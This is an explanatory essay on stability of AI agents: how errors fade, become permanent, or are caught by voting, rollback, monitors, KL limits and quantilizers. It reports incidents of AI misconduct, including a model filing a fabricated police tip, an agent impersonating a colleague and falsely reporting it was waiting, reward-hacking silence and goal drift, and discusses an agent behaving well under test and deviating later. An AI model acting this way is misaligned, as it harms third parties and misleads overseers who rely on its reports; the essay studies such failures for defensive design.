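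The experiments also leave α and γ undetermined. Sessions without a contract have no drift score, so we don't know how fast drift builds up when nothing opposes it. Switching off the recovery mechanism should have shown the effect of γ, since α/γ should rise when γ falls. Instead, each model's average drift was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery. Such close agreement would be surprising in fresh sessions with randomly sampled text, even if recovery had no effect.

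Another result counts against the paper's conclusion. In six-turn sessions with seven models, agents under contract broke the lenient rules about six times per session, while agents without one broke them about 0.1 times. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal lapses that would otherwise be missed. But the paper also states that one evaluator checked both groups against the same rules, and if so, better detection can't explain the difference.

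Eslami and Yu state their assumptions much more plainly. Their theorem assumes that, with all of the agent's decisions frozen, some measure of the loop's distance from its resting point shrinks at a rate of, say, 0.5 per second. Each freedom the agent has then offsets part of that shrinkage. If a switch between controllers can double the measured distance, switches must be at least (ln 2)/0.5, or about 1.4 seconds, apart on average. If slow reasoning and tool calls lower the rate to 0.3, the minimum becomes 2.3 seconds. An agent that always picks the controller that looks best at the moment can thus destabilise a loop by switching too often, even if every controller is stable.

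Eslami and Yu's simulations support the arithmetic. For a system with two variables and two controllers, the theorem required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable at about 1.2 seconds. The simulations did not include a language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for one. Under the theorem, everything also converges to a single resting point, including the agent's memory, which suits a motor controller better than an agent meant to accumulate notes.

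The theory is better supported when the language model only advises a conventional controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which the model sets targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, and a fast controller does the steering. The state is physical and distance is measured in metres or degrees, so engineers can establish the controller's contraction rate in the usual way. The language model's mistakes become a disturbance to the controlled system. If a heating controller accepts only targets between 18 and 22 degrees, no mistake in the target can exceed four degrees.

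Without such a filter, someone has to supply the bound on the model's mistakes. Du and Chan assume that the probability of large errors is limited and show how a stability guarantee would follow, but they describe the result as "a design template, not a theorem". They consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

### A paired-run test

The gap itself can be measured, at least in a sandbox where the whole state can be saved and copied. The general method, which Goyal used in experiments on simulated robots, is to disturb one action and follow what happens. The example below applies this method to a hypothetical coding agent, and its numbers are all invented.

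The agent is working on a program with 200 tests. At step 30 the researchers save its files, notes and context, and start 40 copies from that point. In 20 of them they replace the next action with a plausible mistake, such as an edit to the wrong function. The other 20 continue as normal. All 40 copies then choose their own actions. The distance between two copies is the number of tests that only one of them passes. The experiment estimates λ for whichever system the copies run, either the trusted baseline or the agent.

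Undisturbed copies also diverge, because the model samples its tokens at random. Turning sampling off may not prevent this. Jaca and colleagues cite work in which tiny rounding differences on graphics processors led to different outputs. Giving both copies the same random draws, called a shared-noise coupling, reduces the divergence at first, but once the copies have written different text, the same draw can produce different tokens. The researchers therefore need to know how far undisturbed copies drift apart by chance.

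Experimenters can check whether a mistake still affects an agent's results by comparing disturbed copies of the agent, which made the mistake, with undisturbed ones. The distance between two copies is the number of tests on which their results differ. Experimenters take the average distance between a disturbed and an undisturbed copy, then subtract the mean of the average distances within each group. For a test that passes with probability p in the undisturbed group and q in the disturbed group, this leaves (p − q)². The total over all tests, called the excess, is zero when the mistake no longer affects any test's chance of passing.

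| Steps after the mistake | Disturbed against undisturbed | Within either group | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 0.3 |

The excess is a squared distance, so each step multiplies it by λ². It falls from 20 to 7.0 in five steps, a factor of 0.35. The estimate of λ is therefore the tenth root of 0.35, or 0.90.

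Without the subtraction, the agent seems hardly to recover, because nearly all of the distance left after 20 steps is due to chance. The raw distance falls only from 20 to 10.3 over those steps, or by about 3 per cent per step, and by 1 per cent per step over the last ten. Selecting pairs by their distance can instead overstate recovery. If the researchers follow only the pairs that are furthest apart at step 10, the gap will tend to shrink afterwards even if the agent corrects nothing, for the same reason that unconnected draws gave a slope of −1.

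Short runs are most misleading when contraction is slow. Suppose the true λ is 0.99 and the measured excess can be off by up to two tests in either direction. After five steps the true excess is 18.1, so the measured excess could be anywhere from 16.1 to 20.1. The resulting estimates of λ range from 0.978, which implies a ceiling of about 46ε, to slightly above 1, which implies no ceiling. After 100 steps the true excess is 2.7, and the same margin of error gives estimates of λ between 0.983 and 0.993. Every λ in that range implies a ceiling, though its value is still uncertain by a factor of more than two.

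A short run can also miss a mistake. Suppose the agent's notes wrongly list a function as returning kilometres when it returns miles, and the agent doesn't use that function until 40 steps later. No test result changes before then, so a ten-step trial would record an excess of zero and a perfect recovery. This happens because a distance based on test results leaves out part of the state that affects later steps. Researchers can guard against this by planting several kinds of mistakes, in notes as well as in files, and by following some copies to the end of the task. They also need to plant mistakes at many points in the task, since one experiment gives the rate at only one point.

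Averages also hide rare disasters. Suppose 19 of the 20 disturbed copies recover fully and the last one wrecks the program and fails all 200 tests, while every undisturbed copy passes them all. Each test then passes with probability 1 among the undisturbed copies and 0.95 among the disturbed ones. The excess is 200 × 0.05², or half a test, and the fitted λ looks excellent. Anyone who runs this experiment should therefore report the share of wrecked copies alongside the rate.

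## Which slips can an agent recover from, and which can it not?

Contraction requires the effect of every disturbance to fade, but some effects last however well the agent behaves afterwards. For example, the agent may delete the only copy of a file, send a message to the wrong person or pay an invoice twice. It may also write something false in its own notes and keep relying on it.

On its own, a lasting effect behaves like a slip at λ = 1. Ten mistaken payments of £5 leave an account £50 short until someone returns the money. The effect can also grow, because people may act on a mistaken message and later steps may need a deleted file.

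### When a slip can become permanent

At each step, the two-state agent from earlier slips with probability 0.01 if it is on track and recovers with probability 0.2 if it has slipped. We can add a third state, "lost", which the agent enters from the slipped state with probability 0.01 per step and can never leave. Recovery is then 20 times as likely as loss at each slipped step, so on average one slip in 21 becomes permanent.

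With these numbers, about 36 per cent of runs are lost by step 1,000 and 90 per cent by step 5,000. Just under 5 per cent of the remaining runs are in the slipped state at any time, almost the same share as before. Someone who looked only at the remaining runs would see the same low figure at step 5,000 as at step 100.

The ceiling on deviation no longer holds. Under the baseline, a run on track stays on track and a lost run stays lost, so the Dobrushin coefficient is 1 over any number of steps. The slip rate ε, the chance of recovery (which sets λ) and the chance of loss now determine how quickly runs become lost.

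| Change | Slips that become permanent | Lost by step 1,000 | Lost by step 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 21 | 36% | 90% |
| Half the slip rate | 1 in 21 | 21% | 69% |
| Twice the chance of recovery | 1 in 41 | 21% | 70% |
| Half the chance of loss | 1 in 41 | 21% | 69% |
| All three | 1 in 81 | 6% | 26% |

The three single changes have nearly the same effect because the chance of losing a run at each step is roughly the slip rate times the share of slips that become permanent. Faster recovery can't rescue a lost run, but it lowers that share by giving each slip less time to become permanent. In every row, slips can still become permanent, so almost every run will be lost if the task is long enough.

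### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

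The agent submitted the tip in one step. Fortune reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is a fair description of the impact, but the spam label was not part of the agent's own loop. Restarting the model would have cleared its context but left the tip in the website's records.

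Whether a slip is permanent depends partly on what other people can do about it. Engineers use the term *compensation* for a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one. Anthropic's notice to the police was a compensation because it let them disregard the tip, though it did not undo the submission.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. Instead, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and restoring its memory to an earlier point would not have reversed either of them.

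### Losing the errors but keeping the task

The purpose of a task is often to leave a lasting record. A coding agent has to leave its repair in the program and remember what the user asked for. If the effects of all past events faded, the agent would also lose the user's instructions.

The conflict appears in recurrent networks, which combine each new input with an internal state carried over from the previous step. Suppose such a network contracts at λ = 0.9 and no two of its states are more than a distance D apart. If two runs receive the same last 44 inputs, their states end up at most 1 per cent of D apart, whatever came before. Miller and Hardt proved in 2018 that networks that have no internal state and read only a limited stretch of recent inputs can closely approximate stable recurrent networks. The effect of an instruction that a stable recurrent network receives only at the first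 step therefore fades along with the effects of that step's mistakes.

Setting λ to 1 doesn't solve this. Suppose a memory cell holds +1 if the user wants distances in kilometres and −1 for miles, and noise moves the value by up to 0.01 per step. If the value shrinks by a tenth at each step, the accumulated noise never exceeds 0.1, but after 23 steps it can be larger than the remaining signal. If the value doesn't shrink, the signal stays at 1, but after 100 steps the noise can also reach 1.

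Digital memory avoids both problems by resetting the value at each step to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer. Each reset removes the noise, so the instruction lasts indefinitely. Two runs move together if they have the same instruction and stay apart otherwise. But a single disturbance larger than 1 flips the cell permanently. Written text is much the same, in that a sentence in an agent's notes persists whether it is true or false.

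*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related conflict in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. Plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, trades off against stability, which in that field means keeping what the model learned before. This is nearly the opposite of stability in control theory, where old differences have to disappear. The paper also describes a shift towards storing what an agent learns outside the model, in notes and skill libraries that last from one session to the next. Starting a new session no longer clears a mistake once it has reached those notes.

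The conflict eases if different parts of the state follow different rules. An agent's instructions and limits should persist, and it is safest if the agent rereads them at every step but cannot change them. The instructions and limits are then an input, and under incremental stability two runs with the same inputs can converge without losing what the inputs contain. The reminders that reduced divergence in the customer conversations probably helped in a similar way. The record of what the agent has already sent, paid or deleted should persist too. The agent's beliefs about the environment should contract, which means the agent should recheck them against the environment before acting on them. Its plan should also contract if the agent can rebuild it from the instructions and the present situation.

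Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, mostly from two multi-agent systems that answer questions, gives this some support. In 71 runs, the first fault was in the agents' understanding of the task, for example in a plan or a belief about what a webpage showed. The researchers judged that checking beliefs against the environment would have addressed 41 of the failures. This figure is a rough guide, because a language model made these judgements from written rules and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place.

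### Training on the agent's own mistakes

An agent's chance of recovering depends on its training as well as on how the state is organised. Language model agents often learn from complete runs by a stronger model, which seldom show how to recover from the weaker model's mistakes. DAgger addressed this problem in steering by asking the expert what to do in states the learner had reached, and several versions of this method now exist for language model agents.

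In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a student model started each programming task and an expert model took over at a random turn, up to the thirtieth. The expert received the history so far but wasn't told that another model had written it. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the expert then found and fixed. The student trained only on the expert's part of each run, so that it would learn the recovery but not the preceding mistake. In the three-state chain, this mainly raises the chance of recovery.

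The method improved results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, by a relative 14 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with training on complete expert runs. The larger model resolved 40.0 per cent of the tasks. A comparable published model scored 36.4 per cent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it but 40.2 per cent in its own developers' tests, so the evaluation setup matters about as much as the method. Lauffer and colleagues also had to discard runs with long repetitive loops, even successful ones, because training on them made the student model worse.

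In *on-policy distillation*, the student chooses every action. In each state it reaches, the teacher gives the probabilities it would assign to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This reduces ε in the agent's own states, where the bounds require it to be small. But Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, point out that weak students often fail early in long tasks, so much of the teacher's feedback is on runs that have already gone wrong. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

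Li and colleagues instead chose at random, turn by turn, whether the teacher or the student would act, and reduced the teacher's share as training went on. The teacher supplied its preferred action in every state, even when the student was acting. A student with 4 billion parameters trained this way resolved 27.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.4 per cent after on-policy distillation. A student with 8 billion parameters resolved 29.8 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent. Each difference is about 20 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the advantage was one task for the smaller student and three for the larger.

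We can learn little from this about permanent slips, because the agents worked on isolated copies of programs, where a ruined run wastes only computing time. Training can make irreversible actions rarer, but a teacher can't demonstrate how to recover from them.

### Voting on every step

Redundancy catches errors before they take effect. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solver has to move all the disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

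Each call to the model handled a single move. The model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. Because every call started with a fresh context, earlier explanations, confusions and discarded answers were not carried into later steps, which left little that could cause self-conditioning.

MAKER sampled several answers for each step and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of every other. The effect of a required lead of k votes is easy to work out in the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree. Let each answer be right with probability p. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer k ahead, and the first is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability

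1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is this probability raised to that power.

| Error rate of a single answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in a thousand for answers of normal length, which fits the first row. The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at that error rate, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead just one vote larger.

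*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets MAKER as a recursion that contracts to an error level close to zero. That description holds within a step, where each extra vote of required lead divides the odds of a wrong decision by about 999 when p is 0.999. There is no contraction from one step to the next. If a wrong position won the vote, the next call would start from it, and nothing in the design would correct it. MAKER works by making ε about one in a billion, and it leaves λ at 1.

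Voting can reduce irreversible mistakes in the same proportion if the agents vote on proposals and only the winning one is carried out. If three agents each send an email before comparing results, the vote comes too late to prevent any of the emails.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the model received the strategy in its instructions, every step was similar, and the whole state fitted into three short lists. The state of most work can't be recorded so compactly. *The Horizon Gap* notes that an agent can handle a long task within a short context by summarising or discarding what happened between steps, at some risk to correctness. If the summary omits something that a later step needs, every voter at that step lacks it. Meyerson and colleagues also consider choosing a strategy, rather than carrying one out, an open problem for their method. In a first attempt at breaking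 tasks down automatically, their agents multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error once enough votes were required.

### When the voters share a mistake

The formula assumes that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a similar voting design, justifies this assumption by giving each call to the model a different random seed. Different seeds protect against an unlucky choice of token, but they don't help if the model misreads the same input in the same way every time.

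Even the Towers of Hanoi had steps of this kind. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded very long and badly formatted answers, which removed some of the shared errors.

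One step still took 18 votes. The sample answers show that the wrong voters had read a list of disks from the wrong end. They took disk 14 to be on top of a stack whose top disk was actually disk 2, so they placed disk 13 on it. They agreed on this illegal move but wrote down two different versions of the resulting position. Because answers had to match exactly, the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which probably helped the right answer win.

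More voting makes the outcome worse at a step where each answer is right only 40 per cent of the time and the wrong answers agree. Requiring a lead of three votes then picks the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2 per cent of the time. If one step in 10,000 is like this, a task of a million steps contains about 100 of them, and the one-in-a-billion error rate on the other steps hardly matters.

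Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models from different developers decided how prediction markets should be settled. Each was right about 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent, but the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and the vote reached only 82.93 per cent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes such correlations to a hidden bias that, when active, leads many agents to the same wrong answer. Counting votes can't detect this bias, because agreement looks the same whether the voters are right or wrong, but a check that uses other information,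 such as running a program's tests, can.

### Going back to an earlier state

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state, and *rollback* means returning to it. Rollback is the strongest possible contraction for everything in the copy, because it removes the whole gap in one step. It works only if someone notices the slip and the checkpoint was saved before the slip happened.

Both conditions are hard to meet. In the failures Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run, so a recent checkpoint would often have contained the fault already. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in something like the plan, the task description or a rule for when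 to stop, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Even when agents or tools flagged a deviation, as happened in 29 runs, no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind the loop it was stuck in, and the loop came back in another form. These results may understate how often agents recover, because the sample contained only failed runs, and runs in which an agent removed its error would mostly have succeeded.

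Rollback can also create permanent slips. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, then crashes, and its software restores it to a point before the payment. It has no record of paying, so it pays again. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key to each request so the bank can recognise a repeat. Wang and colleagues explain that this protection can fail for language model agents, because the model rewrites the request and the new version may not match the old key. The record of committed actions therefore has to stay outside the state that rollback restores.

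Delaying an irreversible action is often easier than reversing it. An email program can hold messages for a while before sending them, and a storage service can keep deleted files for 30 days. We can add such a delay to the three-state chain by making a slip permanent only if the agent hasn't repaired it within a fixed number of steps. With a recovery chance of 0.2 per step, 1.2 per cent of slips (0.8^20) are still unrepaired after a delay of 20 steps, and about 42 per cent of runs are lost by step 5,000. With a delay of 40 steps, only about one slip in 7,500 becomes permanent, and 0.6 per cent of runs are lost by then.

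The delay helps only because of contraction. A fifth of the remaining slips disappear at each step, so each extra step of delay cuts the permanent share by a fifth. Holding messages in an outbox for an hour doesn't help if the agent never rechecks them.

### Handing over in time

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s, pairs a capable controller that nobody has fully verified with a simpler one that engineers trust. A monitor lets the capable controller act while the system is well inside the region from which the trusted one can recover. If the next step could take the system out of that region, the monitor switches to the trusted controller.

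In the van example, the baseline moves the van from an offset of x metres to 0.5x + 0.5x³. It can recover from any offset below one metre, but a steady outward slip of 20 centimetres took the van past that point. Suppose a monitor hands control to the baseline whenever the offset exceeds 80 centimetres. From 80 centimetres or less, the baseline's move plus the slip takes the van to at most 86 centimetres. The baseline alone then brings it back to 74 or less and the agent can resume, so the van never goes further out than 86 centimetres, however long the drive.

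To set the monitor's threshold, we need a limit on how far the agent can move the van in one step, but we don't need to know why or how often the agent slips. If a slip could move the van 50 centimetres, the monitor would have to hand over to the baseline by the time the van was about 68 centimetres from the middle of the lane. If a slip could move it a metre, no threshold would work, because one slip could carry the van from the middle of the lane to the edge of the region from which the baseline can recover.

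Many actions of language model agents are of that last kind. An agent can do everything right and then delete a database with its next command. A monitor has to check each action before it takes effect, because a monitor that watches only the state would detect the problem too late. The designers also have to identify which actions can't be reversed. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions covered logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but submitting an ordinary form left a false record with the police.

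A language model agent also needs something to hand control to. In practice, this often means stopping and asking a person. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping can preserve safety but leave the task unfinished. Sometimes stopping is itself unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both the old and the new copies unusable, so it should hand over control before the move begins.

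## Does staying close to a trusted baseline keep an agent safe?

An incremental stability bound holds for every sequence of deviations within its limit, whether the agent deviates on purpose or by mistake. Suppose the van's baseline contracts at λ = 0.9, and a saboteur who knows the road and the controller chooses every one-centimetre slip. The most damaging plan is to slip to the same side each time, and even then the gap never exceeds ten centimetres. If the slips fall to the left and right at random, the typical gap is only 2.3 centimetres. At λ = 0.99, the worst-case gap rises to one metre and the typical random gap to seven centimetres. Unlike the bound, a trial with accidental errors can badly understate the gap that deliberate ones could cause.

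Measuring ε in tests isn't enough, because an agent that recognises a test could stay within a centimetre of the baseline there and steer into a wall later. Something outside the agent has to enforce the limit even when the agent would rather break it, such as a filter that keeps each steering command within a centimetre of the baseline's before it reaches the wheels.

### Harm within the permitted distance

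Even an enforced limit guarantees only that the agent stays near the baseline. A payments program allowed to differ from its baseline by a penny per payment could take £10,000 by underpaying a million customers by a penny each. A self-driving car allowed to stray ten centimetres from its baseline path could still hit a parked car's mirror five centimetres from that path.

The distance may also miss important differences. Two plans can have similar embeddings even if only one of them deletes the backup. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a language model's internal activity had moved from its usual assistant character. Playing an angel moved it about as far as playing a demon, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

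A limit on the average deviation is weaker still, because one slip of a metre in 1,000 otherwise perfect steps averages only a millimetre per step. A contracting loop would correct that slip if the van were still on the road, but it can't correct an irreversible action.

The baseline itself may be wrong. If it plans its route on a map that still shows a demolished bridge, a loop that contracts well will lead every agent to the missing bridge. A baseline may also have earned trust only on certain tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They used a linear control system, a simulated quadcopter and a language model that worked with customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but agents matched the safe teacher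 considerably less well on new tasks.

Slutzky and colleagues prove a result for the linear system that may explain this. Their safe controller must do as well as possible under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Under some technical conditions, it can change much more sharply from one task to the next than the best controller that ignores disturbances, and functions that change sharply are generally harder to learn. A small ε on familiar tasks may therefore not carry over to new ones, particularly when the baseline is careful.

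### What 0.01 nats per step allows

For agents that choose actions at random, designers can instead limit how much the action probabilities differ from the baseline's. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the one they started from. The divergence between whole runs is the sum of the average divergences at each step. It can grow without limit as runs get longer, even if the states contract, because every past deviation still counts in full. At 0.01 nats per step, the total reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps.

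An agent can stay within this budget and still show, in every run, a behaviour that the baseline shows in only one run out of 22,026. This happens if the agent draws only from the runs in which the behaviour occurs, in the same proportions as the baseline. Each of these runs is then 22,026 times as likely under the agent as under the baseline, so the divergence is ln 22,026, or about 10 nats.

The table gives the highest probability that an agent can give to a rare behaviour within a total budget.

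| Total budget | Per step, over 1,000 steps | Baseline: 1 in 22,026 | Baseline: 1 in a million | Baseline: 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.0001 | 2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 0.001 | 14% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 0.01 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

An agent can behave very differently from its baseline over a long task even if no single step looks odd. Suppose the baseline tosses a fair coin at each step, and the agent's coin comes up heads 57 per cent of the time. The agent's KL divergence from the baseline is just under 0.01 nats per toss. Over 1,000 tosses, the agent gets at least 550 heads in about 90 per cent of runs, while the baseline does so in about one run in 1,150.

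An agent can also use up most of its allowed divergence early in a task. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the teacher's first few empty replies. After those, the original model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time.

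Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, so the divergence per token fell. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, and the arithmetic above supports this.

### When the baseline is only a model of the trusted policy

The original language model in such training is an imitation of human writers, and an agent can be close to the model in KL divergence, and the model close to the humans, while the agent is far from the humans. Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes a database, but a model of the engineer does so once in 1,000 runs. The engineer's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats. An agent identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineer.

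Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result for an idealised imitator that weighs every program that could have produced the engineer's past actions, giving shorter programs more weight. When something happens for the first time, nothing in the record rules out the hypothesis that the engineer will from then on do whatever maximises some reward. If describing that switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the hypothesis has a weight of at least 2^(−20). An agent can then pursue the reward for the rest of its existence with a total divergence from the imitator of no more than 20 ln 2, or about 14 nats. More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

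Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system is such an imitator. In their experiment, silence was a simple policy that earned a high reward, but they didn't test whether high-reward policies are simple in general. The experiment does show that a real model can give a simple, unhelpful behaviour enough probability for training to exploit.

A KL limit works better when the baseline is the trusted policy itself, because anything that policy would never do keeps a probability of zero. A limit on total variation distance doesn't guarantee this, since a limit of 0.01 still lets the agent do something the policy would never do in one run out of 100.

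Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the engineer gives it. The leftover probability is the chance that the imitator asks the engineer for help instead of acting. If one plausible model gives deleting a database zero probability, the imitator does too. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the engineer. Requests for help become rare over time, but someone has to be available to answer them, and nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently.

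### Quantilizers

A limit on KL divergence constrains only an average, so an agent can still make a few actions much more likely than the baseline does. A *quantilizer* limits the increase for each action. Jessica Taylor of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of a program that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

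A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by how useful they seem. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's choices, and picks among them in the baseline's proportions. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected amount of any harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. This holds even for harms the designer never thought of. With q = 0.01, a crash that the baseline would cause once in a million tasks happens at most once in 10,000.

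If 1/q is 22,026, the divergence from the baseline is again 10 nats. But the probability of a one-in-a-billion behaviour can rise only to about one in 45,000, whereas a KL limit of 10 nats would let it reach 52 per cent. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected usefulness for a given cap on how much likelier any action can become.

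The fraction q has to be set for the whole task, because the factors for each step multiply. If a quantilizer acts at every step and discards only the least useful 1 per cent of the baseline's options each time, the cap on harm over 1,000 steps is 0.99^(−1000), or about 23,000, times the baseline's harm.

The guarantee is also useful only if the baseline's own expected cost is small. *When to use quantilization* doubts that it is in fully general, autonomous tasks, because ordinary actions may have far-reaching "butterfly effects". Quantilizers look more suitable for narrow tasks in which doing slightly better than a person is enough.

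### Do agents return to their goals?

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent one goal, such as maximising profit, then showed it news items and emails in favour of a competing one, such as lowering emissions. They scored each agent by comparing its purchases with those in a baseline run without this pressure. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree.

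Their main score covers all purchases since the start, so it can't show a full recovery. If an agent buys the wrong stocks for ten quarters and the right ones for the next 20, with the same budget each quarter, it still scores a third. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) scored the current portfolio instead, so an agent that corrects its holdings returns to zero. All the newer models they tested, from 2025, stayed close to zero over 30 steps of pressure.

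They then had these models take over a run in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. This resembles a paired-run test, because the instructions are the same and only the history differs. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal within ten steps. In a longer simulation where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did. So models vary in their ability to recover, and a model that never drifts by itself may lack that ability.

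In the longer simulation, several models identified the right goal and bought the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. After 30 purchases of the wrong stocks and ten of the right ones, all of equal size, 75 per cent of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks. The earlier deviations remain even though the new purchases are correct, as slips do when λ is 1.

Some agents drift from their instructions towards values instilled in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three models readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to neglect security or privacy. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. An agent may also silently lose its constraints when software compresses its history to save space, according to evidence cited in *The Horizon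 Gap*.

It can be hard to tell what counts as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that an agent may change its priorities because it has new intelligence or because it has misread its orders, and that testers have no standard way to tell these apart. It also cites benchmarks in which agents had high success rates but recovered poorly after a change of goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a second agent to detect drift and intervene, since each action in a drifting run can look plausible by itself. If this works, the two agents together may shrink deviations over time even though the first agent alone doesn't.

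### Persona drift and its correction

Language models also have a default character, the helpful assistant their developers trained them to be. *Persona drift* is movement away from this character or from another that a user has assigned. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity, the Assistant Axis, that separates the default assistant from characters such as a bard or a ghost. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three open models stayed near the assistant end of this axis while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or asked the models about their own nature.

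The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on that message, and less on where the model was before. If so, a model should soon reach about the same position in any two conversations with the same messages, as contraction requires. But the messages would determine that position, so a user who keeps pressing can keep the model away from the assistant end of the axis. The regressions left out the model's earlier position, so they don't measure how much of an earlier displacement remains.

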